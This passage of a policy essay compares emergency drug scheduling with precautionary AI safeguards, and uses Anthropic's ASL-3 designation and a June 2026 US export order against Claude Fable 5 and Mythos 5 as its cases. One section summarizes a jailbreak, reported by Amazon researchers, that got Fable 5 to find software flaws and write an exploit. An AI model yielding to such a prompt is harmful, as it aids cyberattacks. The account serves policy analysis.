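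The second change made approval almost impossible. Toxicologists normally test a new chemical on animals before giving it to people, and the available alternatives could not establish low risk on their own. No product appears to have received full approval since. The law still exists, but in practice it is a ban. In 2019 Parliament brought back temporary drug orders.

A rule that requires proof of safety depends on someone being able to produce the proof. In New Zealand, the law barred manufacturers from using certain tests, and they knew which ones. AI companies could face a similar problem without knowing which tests they need. If a company may drop its safeguards only after ruling out a dangerous capability, and the available tests cannot rule it out, the safeguards will stay on whether or not the model has the capability.

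### Review dates in AI frameworks

When Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it promised to keep evaluating the model. It said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. The announcement gave no date for this decision and specified no test for making it. The wording also allowed Anthropic to keep the safeguards after a reassuring result, whereas the SAFE Act would have given DEA 90 days to act on such a result.

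| Measure | First period | Extension | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency order | Up to 2 years | 1 year, if permanent proceedings have begun | Control ends |
| UK temporary order | Up to 1 year | None, but ministers can make a new order | Control ends |
| New Zealand notice, 2011 | 1 year | Up to 1 year, once | Control ends |
| New Zealand's 2013 Act | No limit | Not needed | Product stays banned |
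| Safeguards on Claude Opus 4 | No limit | Not needed | Safeguards stay |

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as those on Opus 4. This turned a precaution that it had described as possibly temporary into a standing commitment, although it had never announced that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Congress similarly made the temporary controls on the fentanyl class permanent, but Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes.

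Most AI companies' review dates apply to the framework as a whole. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI also committed to a yearly review in its April 2025 framework. In such a review, staff consider whether the thresholds and safeguards still make sense in general, so they could complete every review on time without asking whether a particular model still needs its restrictions.

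Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI come closer to a review of individual designations. The code asks signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But these reviews are mainly meant to catch risks that have grown or that the company missed. A company can satisfy them by explaining that its safeguards are sufficient, without considering whether they are necessary.

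None of these rules appears to set an expiry date for a precautionary designation or require the developer to run the study that could end it. DEA's condition for a third year of temporary scheduling is stricter in this respect, because the agency must start a full review of that drug.

Safeguards adopted under a precautionary designation usually outlast the model that prompted them. Developers retire their models after a year or two, but they usually give the next model the same safeguards, on the reasonable assumption that a more capable model is at least as dangerous. If the original designation was a mistake, it may carry over to every later model until one does cross the threshold.

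### When evidence comes slowly

The main argument against automatic expiry is that time alone does not make a drug or a model safer. If an agency imposed controls because it put the probability of danger at 10 percent, and researchers have produced no new evidence in two years, the probability is still about 10 percent, and the agency would be wrong to let the controls expire.

A lack of reported harm is sometimes informative. If a drug has been widely available for two years and no laboratory has linked it to a death, it is probably less dangerous than the agency feared. This inference is weaker for AI, because effective safeguards could also explain a lack of reported harm.

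Frequent deadlines also increase the risk of an accidental lapse. If Congress had a 5 percent chance of missing each deadline because of an unrelated dispute, the chance of at least one lapse over ten deadlines would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Congress met all ten deadlines for the fentanyl class, but some with little time to spare.

Defenders of sunset clauses can reply that an official doesn't need to prove that a danger is real to renew a control. She could be required to say how likely she now thinks the danger is, what she has done since the last renewal to find out, and what result would persuade her to end the control. A study that is under way and needs another year would justify a renewal, but a second renewal with no study under way would be much harder to defend. For the fentanyl class, Congress could have demanded a list of the substances tested so far and the results.

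The length of the period also affects what evidence is available at renewal. The laboratory trial of novices, the best evidence so far on models like Opus 4, appeared nine months after Anthropic released the model. Under a six-month limit, Anthropic would have had to renew the safeguards before seeing the results. A one-year limit would have let it use the results, though it would probably have renewed the safeguards anyway, because the trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect.

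Written reasons can become boilerplate, particularly if the person who writes them also judges whether they are good enough. Britain reduces this risk by requiring ministers to consult an outside council before they make a new order. An AI company would need a similar check even more, because it bears much of the expense of its own safeguards. DEA generally wants to keep its controls, so automatic expiry restrains the agency, but it would let an AI company drop its safeguards just by waiting. A review date on which the company had to publish its reasons for keeping or dropping them would prevent that.

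## How often provisional classifications are reversed

Review and expiry dates correct mistakes only if the people in charge sometimes let a control end, and DEA rarely has. Since 1985 it has temporarily scheduled 141 individually named substances, and 124 of those cases have been settled. Only three substances ended up uncontrolled, the last in 2004. These three are reversals, meaning the provisional classification ended and no permanent one replaced it. A case in which control ended and DEA later restored it is a lapse.

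### Counting DEA's temporary listings

The count starts from DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025), a chronological list of the agency's decisions from 1971 to November 17, 2025. One asterisk marks a temporary order under the emergency power, two asterisks mark an extension, and "NC" means not controlled. A single asterisk appears beside 131 substances, excluding the order on the whole fentanyl class. Later rows usually show what happened to each substance.

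Ten of the 131 substances have no permanent row, though they are permanently in Schedule I. Congress itself listed seven of them in 2012: five synthetic cannabinoids and the stimulants MDPV and mephedrone. The other three are hallucinogens known as NBOMe compounds, which also lack a permanent row in the alphabetical edition of DEA's *Scheduling Actions*. A reader who relied on the list alone would count 13 reversals among the 109 settled cases, or 12 percent, instead of three.

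DEA placed ten more substances under temporary control after the list ends. It added the sedative bromazolam in March (DEA, 2026) and 2-fluorodeschloroketamine, a relative of the anaesthetic ketamine, in May (DEA, 2026). In August it added O-desmethyltramadol and the four drugs in the cychlorphine order, according to its online list of notices, and the three kratom-related compounds in a separate order.

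Over the same period, 15 substances moved from temporary to permanent control. DEA made control of two nitazenes permanent in December 2025 and of two more in a January order. Its March rule did the same for five sedatives from the same family as Valium. DEA (2026) made control of the synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-4en-PINACA permanent in April. The other five cannabinoids from DEA's 2023 order followed in May, four in one rule and CUMYL-PEGACLONE in another.

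| | To November 17, 2025 | To December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporarily scheduled by name | 131 | 141 |
| Still temporary | 22 | 17 |
| Settled | 109 | 124 |
| Permanently controlled | 106 | 121 |
| Ended uncontrolled | 3 | 3 |
| Reversals as a share of settled cases | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The order on 7-OH will add one more temporary listing when it takes effect on December 9.

Other ways of counting also give low rates. DEA has permanently scheduled, by name, 31 substances that it first controlled through the fentanyl class order, and including them lowers the rate to 1.9 percent. But DEA often schedules several related drugs in one order, so the outcomes are not independent. If orders are counted instead of drugs, 2 of the 44 with settled outcomes, or 4.5 percent, included a reversal.

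The reversal rate has fallen over time. All three reversals were among the first 26 substances, which DEA scheduled between 1985 and 2003. It issued no more emergency orders until 2011. Of the substances it has scheduled since then, 98 have a final outcome, and none of them ended up uncontrolled. If three reversals fell at random among the 124 substances, the chance that all three would be in the first 26 is under 1 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the contrast, because two of the three reversals came from the same order.

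### The three drugs that ended up uncontrolled

On November 29, 1985, DEA placed eight relatives of fentanyl in Schedule I under one order. Two of them, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, left the schedule exactly a year later, when DEA let the order expire for them. DEA had included these two because of their structure rather than evidence of abuse.

A very small difference in structure misled the agency. In fentanyl, a chain of two carbon atoms connects the piperidine ring to a benzene ring, while benzylfentanyl has only one carbon atom there. Thenylfentanyl is likewise one carbon atom shorter than thiofentanyl, another drug in the same order, whose scheduling DEA made permanent in 1987. In 2020 DEA began regulating benzylfentanyl again, this time as a chemical that traffickers use to make fentanyl.

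The third reversal concerned TFMPP, a drug that sellers often combined with the stimulant BZP to imitate MDMA (ecstasy). DEA temporarily scheduled TFMPP and BZP together in September 2002. A year later, it proposed to schedule both permanently and extended the temporary controls by six months, the most the law then allowed. On March 18, 2004, two days before the extension ran out, DEA published a final rule that kept BZP in Schedule I and released TFMPP from control. Since DEA had proposed to keep both, it most likely released TFMPP because of an HHS recommendation against control.

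In all three cases, DEA had scheduled the drug alongside a more dangerous related drug, and it stopped being controlled once the agency had to justify controlling it individually. SR-17018 is in a similar position now, since most of the evidence in its order concerns cychlorphine.

### Lapses and retreats

DEA extended the temporary listing of another drug from the 1985 order, beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, until May 29, 1987. On that day, DEA made the listings of five related drugs permanent but not this one, which was then uncontrolled for more than seven months, until January 8, 1988. DEA had proposed permanent control in 1986 and never dropped the proposal, so the listing lapsed through accident or delay.

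MDMA's case took longer because people fought the listing. DEA first proposed to control MDMA in July 1984, before it had used the emergency power. Some psychiatrists who had been giving the drug to patients during therapy asked for a hearing. DEA temporarily scheduled MDMA in 1985 while the case continued. The administrative law judge recommended Schedule III, but DEA permanently placed MDMA in Schedule I in November 1986.

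Opponents of MDMA's Schedule I listing won a hearing and then an appeal. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled for Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who had challenged the listing. The court held that DEA had used the wrong test by treating the lack of FDA approval as proof that MDMA had no accepted medical use. DEA removed MDMA from the schedules on January 27, 1988, then applied a different test and returned it to Schedule I on March 23. The eight-week gap was not a reversal of the emergency listing, because a permanent rule had already replaced the temporary order.

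DEA published its kratom notice in August 2016 and withdrew it in October without issuing an order. Because no control took effect, neither mitragynine nor 7-OH appears in the list of scheduling actions. Counting both as reversals would raise the rate to 4 percent (5 of 126). Nobody appears to have published a count of other emergency notices that DEA abandoned, so the number of drugs that narrowly avoided temporary control is unknown. DEA is now partly reversing its 2016 withdrawal by scheduling concentrated 7-OH, but mitragynine is still uncontrolled.

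MGPI is the closest DEA has come to a reversal since 2004, because the December order will release kratom leaf containing natural traces of MGPI from Schedule I. Concentrated MGPI will stay in Schedule I, so the table lists MGPI as an open case.

### Ordinary proposals that DEA withdrew

DEA more often withdraws a proposal to schedule a drug permanently when it has not issued an emergency order. In January 2022 it proposed placing five tryptamines, a family of mostly hallucinogenic drugs, in Schedule I. In April it proposed the same for two hallucinogens, DOI and DOC. Neuroscientists widely use DOI to study a serotonin receptor. Scientists and companies objected to both proposals and requested hearings. DEA withdrew the first proposal in July and the second in August.

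Since 2009, according to the list of scheduling actions, DEA has proposed putting 16 drugs in Schedule I by the ordinary procedure without controlling them first. It completed the process for nine and withdrew the other seven. The seven came from only two proposals, so the fairer figure is 2 withdrawals in 11 proposals. That rate is still far higher than the rate for temporary listings, which had zero reversals among 98.

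Part of the difference is probably that DEA had a weaker case against drugs that mattered more to laboratories than to street dealers. But the procedures also affect how easily researchers can fight a proposal and how easily DEA can withdraw it. DOI was legal throughout the dispute in 2022, so researchers could keep working with it while they fought the proposal, and DEA could withdraw without legalising anything. When DEA proposes to make an emergency listing permanent, the drug has usually been in Schedule I for about two years. If DEA withdraws the proposal then, people can start selling the drug again, and officials may be blamed for any deaths.

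DEA later revived both withdrawn proposals. It proposed again to schedule DOI and DOC in December 2023, and on September 23, 2026, it published a new proposal for the same five tryptamines. The scientists who opposed the first tryptamine proposal had gained about four years, but DEA had not accepted that the drugs should stay uncontrolled.

### What could explain the low rate

A low reversal rate could mean that DEA seldom makes mistakes or that reviewers seldom correct them. Let *h* be the share of temporarily scheduled drugs that do not belong in Schedule I, and *d* the chance that a review releases such a drug. If reviewers never release a drug that does belong there, the reversal rate is *h* × *d*. The rate would be 2.4 percent if 2.4 percent of the listings were mistaken and reviewers caught every one, or if 24 percent were mistaken and reviewers caught one in ten.

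#### Good selection

DEA may simply pick the right drugs. Of the 98 settled substances since 2011, 88 belong to four families: 39 synthetic cannabinoids, 20 cathinones (stimulants often sold as "bath salts"), 17 relatives of fentanyl and 12 nitazenes. Scientists already understood the mechanisms of many drugs in these families, and sellers choose new versions because their effects are similar. HHS's early results on the fentanyl class fit this explanation.

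Better testing before DEA acts may also have reduced mistakes. In 2025, DEA had receptor results for all seven nitazenes before it scheduled them. Similar tests would probably have identified benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl as mistakes. If DEA goes back to scheduling drugs mainly by resemblance, as it did with MGM-16, its past accuracy will be weak evidence that the new listings are correct.

A drug can also be active without being dangerous enough for Schedule I. Doctors in Japan prescribe etizolam, one of the five sedatives whose temporary scheduling DEA made permanent in March 2026, for anxiety. Valium, a related drug, is in Schedule IV, but reviewers could not put etizolam there because it has no accepted medical use in the United States. All 106 substances whose temporary scheduling had become permanent by November 2025 went into Schedule I. That may reflect the lack of a suitable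 milder category as much as the danger of the drugs.

#### Weak review

The review may instead be too weak to find mistakes. At least nine of the 121 permanent listings did not depend on an eight-factor analysis. Congress made seven of them by statute. DEA made the other two, both nitazenes, permanent in December 2025 under a provision for drugs that an international treaty requires the United States to control. This provision lets the agency act "without regard to the findings required" for ordinary scheduling. DEA has also used it for other opioids, so the total is higher than nine.

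A treaty listing still involves some scientific review, because a World Health Organization committee assesses a drug before the countries in the treaty system vote to control it. But HHS then has no chance to recommend against control, as it probably did with TFMPP. A second review by the same kind of experts might well agree with the first, but there is no way to know when that review never took place.

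DEA can also extend an order without new evidence of harm. In December 2025, it extended the controls on MDMB-4en-PINACA one day before they were due to expire. It justified the extension by citing the dangers of letting the controls lapse "for the reasons expressed in the temporary scheduling order" from two years earlier. In the same issue of the Federal Register, DEA proposed permanent control, which, unlike the extension, required an HHS recommendation.

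Outsiders seldom challenge the agency's reasoning, even once they can contest a permanent rule, because a street drug usually has no lawful manufacturer to pay for lawyers and expert witnesses. Psychiatrists objected to the scheduling of MDMA, and researchers and companies objected to the scheduling of DOI and the tryptamines, but no legal business has a reason to object for most synthetic cannabinoids.

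#### Evidence that arrives too late

The restrictions on research may stop scientists from producing the evidence that would clear a drug. DEA's record of decontrolled substances gives some support for this. Between 2010 and November 2025, DEA removed seven substances or products from the schedules altogether. Three were opioid blockers or related compounds, two were chemicals for brain scans, one was a cannabidiol medicine and one was fenfluramine, which doctors prescribe for epilepsy. Companies had a commercial reason to collect evidence on drugs like these, and none of the seven was in Schedule I when DEA removed it.

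The early reversals are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. DEA learned enough about benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl while both were in Schedule I to stop controlling them after one year. Basic receptor tests need little material, and DEA can commission them itself. These tests can show that a drug is inactive, but not that an active drug is fairly safe or would help patients. Establishing that can take years of work by scientists who have chosen to study the drug.

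No temporarily scheduled drug appears to have been released from control because scientists found a medical use for it. SR-17018 may be a useful test case. If DEA wants to keep it in Schedule I through the ordinary scheduling process, HHS will have to evaluate it separately from cychlorphine.

Good selection probably explains most of the low reversal rate since 2011, because so many of the drugs were close copies of ones already known to be dangerous. The other two explanations matter more for unusual drugs, especially those with possible medical uses. There are so few of these that we can't tell much from the overall rate about how well DEA handles them.

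### Data that would separate the explanations

An independent laboratory could estimate *h* by testing a random sample of the permanent listings. The staff should not know which samples are scheduled drugs and which inactive comparison chemicals. If they tested 60 listed drugs and found all of them active, the share of inactive drugs among all permanent listings would very probably be below 5 percent. Finding ten inactive drugs among the 60 would suggest that reviewers had been missing many mistakes. Drugs that proved active would need further studies of abuse potential, since activity alone does not justify Schedule I.

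The quality of review would be easier to judge if HHS published a single table of its recommendations, including those against control and those that led DEA to drop a plan before announcing it. It would also help to know what HHS learned between the temporary order and its recommendation. If HHS usually received new studies and still agreed with DEA, that would be better evidence that DEA selects substances well than agreement based on the original file.

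Researchers could measure the effect of restrictions by comparing publications on similar compounds before and after one of them entered Schedule I. The five tryptamines are useful for this because they stayed out of Schedule I after DEA withdrew its proposal in 2022, while two others, AMT and 5-MeO-DIPT, have been in it since 2003. If research on the uncontrolled drugs grew much faster, the restrictions may be part of the reason. But scientists may also avoid a drug because they already think it is dangerous or uninteresting.

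### AI designations so far

No AI company appears to have withdrawn a precautionary designation because later evidence showed that the model was below the threshold, or to have confirmed one by announcing that the model had crossed it. Anthropic came closest to confirming one in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but the wording was inconsistent and concerned a new model, not Opus 4.

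There are very few precautionary AI designations to count. The main published examples are Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 5.5 and the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Even if one in four such designations were eventually reversed, there would be about an 18 percent chance of seeing no reversals among six (0.75⁶). This calculation also assumes that the companies have finished reviewing all six. The drug count excludes unsettled cases from its rate. By that rule, AI has no reversal rate yet, because none of its cases are clearly settled.

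A change in a company's framework can end a classification without any new evidence about the model. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024, then stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although it had not found GPT-4o to be less persuasive than it had thought. If Anthropic raised its threshold for biological weapons, a model with the same test results might fall below it. Counting such a change as a reversal would make the original designation look mistaken when only the definition had changed.

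Companies can also relax safeguards while still treating a model as dangerous, as Anthropic has done for vetted users. The government's decision to let Anthropic restore two models in July 2026 ended a government restriction, not a company's designation.

A company may retire a model before anyone determines whether its provisional designation was warranted. If Anthropic retires Opus 4 without deciding whether it needed the ASL-3 safeguards, the designation will end with the model, without anyone having found out whether it was a false positive. When a drug leaves the market, its listing remains, and scientists can still test the drug decades later. Outsiders can test a retired model only if the company keeps the weights and gives them access.

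Something like a lapse occurred in AI when Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover its contractors' chats for months. The public learned about this gap only when the company disclosed it, whereas anyone reading the Federal Register in 1987 could have worked out that the DEA's control of beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl had expired.

None of the precautionary AI designations has a clear outcome, and their short history only partly explains this. DEA's first emergency order took effect in April 1985. Within twenty months, the agency had permanently scheduled 3-methylfentanyl and MDMA and had let the emergency scheduling of benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl lapse. Precautionary AI designations are now almost as old as emergency scheduling was at that point. DEA decided so early largely because it had to choose which drugs to keep scheduled under the one-year limit then in force.

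## Emergency government action on AI models

Developers made all the AI designations described so far, but on June 12, 2026, the US government imposed a restriction itself. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored them on July 1, after the department lifted the controls. This is the closest AI counterpart to an emergency scheduling order, because officials restricted a product already in use, on incomplete evidence, to avoid a danger they considered urgent.

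### The June executive order

Ten days earlier, in an executive order of June 2, President Trump had called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give federal agencies access to a model up to 30 days before release. The reviews focus on advanced cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Officials and developers can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

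The order gave security officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the framework covers. They had not finished when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under a different law.

### Ninety minutes' warning

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. As with version 5.1, Fable was the restricted version for general use, and Mythos was for a small group of approved organizations. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify security flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

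Accounts of what happened next conflict. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and the company had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Fortune, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had not previously heard of a national security threat. But the Fortune article also describes several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic therefore seems to have known about the complaint before the order, though perhaps not how seriously officials took it.

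Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

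### An export control on answers

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, and the government does not publish them. The Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

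Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The department can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

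Neither ground fits the order well. The first concerns particular countries, while the order applied equally to a Canadian customer and a French engineer on Anthropic's staff. The second covers technology that the government has identified through a process with a public comment period, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. "Is informed" letters in general may not require that review, but this does not explain how the models came to count as an identified technology.

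It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The export control bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

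The government could reply that a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Someone with a compiled program can, with enough effort, work back to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought some answers, such as ones that help people carry out cyberattacks, might themselves count as controlled technology. Even so, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak before it could justify blocking every answer.

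No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

### What the government disclosed

In the letter, Lutnick identified the hazard as diversion of the models to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users might do with the models or why the risk had become unacceptable three days after their release.

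Anthropic had to work out the rest from conversations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It objected that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It added that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

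The company later compared Fable 5 with other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, but Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

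Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but anyone who has the report can easily check the company's claim about the other models, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. If the claim is right, blocking Fable 5 prevented very little of the harm shown in the report, because an attacker could have used another model. In the decision rule, *H* would be close to zero for that technique, however dangerous the underlying flaws were.

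The better argument for the order is that a variation on the prompt that got past the filters might have unlocked stronger abilities. Anthropic itself considers the model underlying Fable 5 better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials could not rule out that risk in an afternoon. This would have been a reasonable ground for a short precautionary order, but nobody in the government has publicly made the case in any detail.

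Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after an update and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear whether the researchers had reached that view by June 12.

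### How the models came back

The department loosened the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks" without describing it. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models.

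Anthropic had committed to looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releasing models, and reporting malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

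Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. The classifier is the only specific technical fix Anthropic described. Two of the three commitments are general promises about future conduct, and Anthropic says it had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years.

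This was a reversal by the definition used for drugs, but that does not show that the order was a mistake. A supporter can say that the order worked because it made Anthropic fix a weakness, and a critic can say that it took two models away from customers for 18 days over something other models could already do. Anthropic thinks the technique exposed only routine defensive work, but it agreed to block the technique. Users therefore still face extra refusals, even though the order has ended.

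Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 for late June. After OpenAI showed the government what the model could do, officials asked the company to start with a small group, and on June 26 it released the model to about 20 government-approved partners. According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time a US company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release.

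OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that outsiders could not establish, such as which models it covered and who had seen it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). However, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework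 leaves out open models.

### Compared with an emergency drug order

| | Emergency scheduling | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Notice and order in the Federal Register | None; journalists obtained the letter |
| Notice | At least 30 days | About 90 minutes, by one account |
| Outside scientific opinion | DEA must consider any comments from HHS | No required second opinion; CAISI is part of the same department |
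| Time limit | Two years, with a possible third | None |
| Appeal | No direct review of the temporary order, but defendants can challenge it | Export controls are exempt from the usual law on suing agencies |

Emergency drug scheduling has more safeguards than the order against Anthropic on nearly every point, although critics already consider it hasty. The most important safeguard may be the publication of grounds. DEA published its evidence on the seven nitazenes, so anyone can see where it was thin. Nobody outside the government can check the evidence behind the Anthropic order in this way.

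On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for much of the missing information. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what the factual basis for the order was, who had done the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same capability, and what would lead the department to lift the controls. DEA has to address questions like the first one before it can schedule a drug.

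The routes of appeal are more alike than the other rows of the table. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts these controls from the federal provisions that require public comment on new rules and let people challenge agency decisions in court. A company can probably still argue that an official exceeded the statute, as Legion did, or violated the Constitution. It could also defy the order and raise these arguments as a defence, but it would risk criminal penalties, like the shopkeeper with a temporarily scheduled product.

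Yet the AI order ended after 18 days. If DEA had published a notice on a drug on June 12, it could not have issued an order by then. Procedure probably explains little of the difference. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, could reach senior officials by telephone, and could change its product within days. Most street drugs have no comparable advocate, and a chemist cannot change the effects of an existing molecule.

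Export control law already has a provisional procedure that looks more like temporary scheduling. The Commerce Department can list an item in a holding category, and the listing expires after one year unless the department extends it or moves the item to a permanent category. In January 2020 it listed software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. It accepted public comments after the listing took effect, and later extended the listing more than once. Mayer Brown suggests using the same category for AI models after officials have identified the technical features that concern them. Other developers would then know what might bring their own models under export controls.

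### Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Union classifies models more slowly and formally. A developer whose model reaches the AI Act's computing threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can submit arguments against that presumption with the notification. The presumption stands if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient.

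For a model below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission's criteria include the model's size, training data, capabilities and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

A designated model can stay on the market, but its developer must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to defeat its safeguards. A mistaken designation would therefore impose burdens closer to those of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards than to those of Schedule I.

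A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. This is a weaker check than a sunset clause, because the Commission may decline to reassess, and the designation continues if nobody acts. A developer who thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would have to go to the EU courts instead.

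The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on its own initiative. It has had little need to, since the largest developers' leading models generally exceed the computing threshold. The amendments to the Act that it proposed in November 2025 would not change this procedure.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The last of these powers is the nearest European equivalent of the June order. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act immediately, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision, neither of which Lutnick's order guaranteed.

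### State laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate large AI developers mainly by requiring disclosure. California requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a framework but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois has similar rules that take effect at the same time, and from 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits.

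None of the three laws appears to let an official place a model in a risk category, even temporarily. The states can penalize a developer that fails to publish or follow its framework, but the developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not include that rule.

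### Secrecy and speed

Critics of the federal approach worry less about the June order than about what the same powers would allow. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. No one has shown that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if the framework were secret.

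Anthropic's history with the administration makes the worry more concrete. In February and March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record justifying those actions "slim". In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. When the export order came in June, Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

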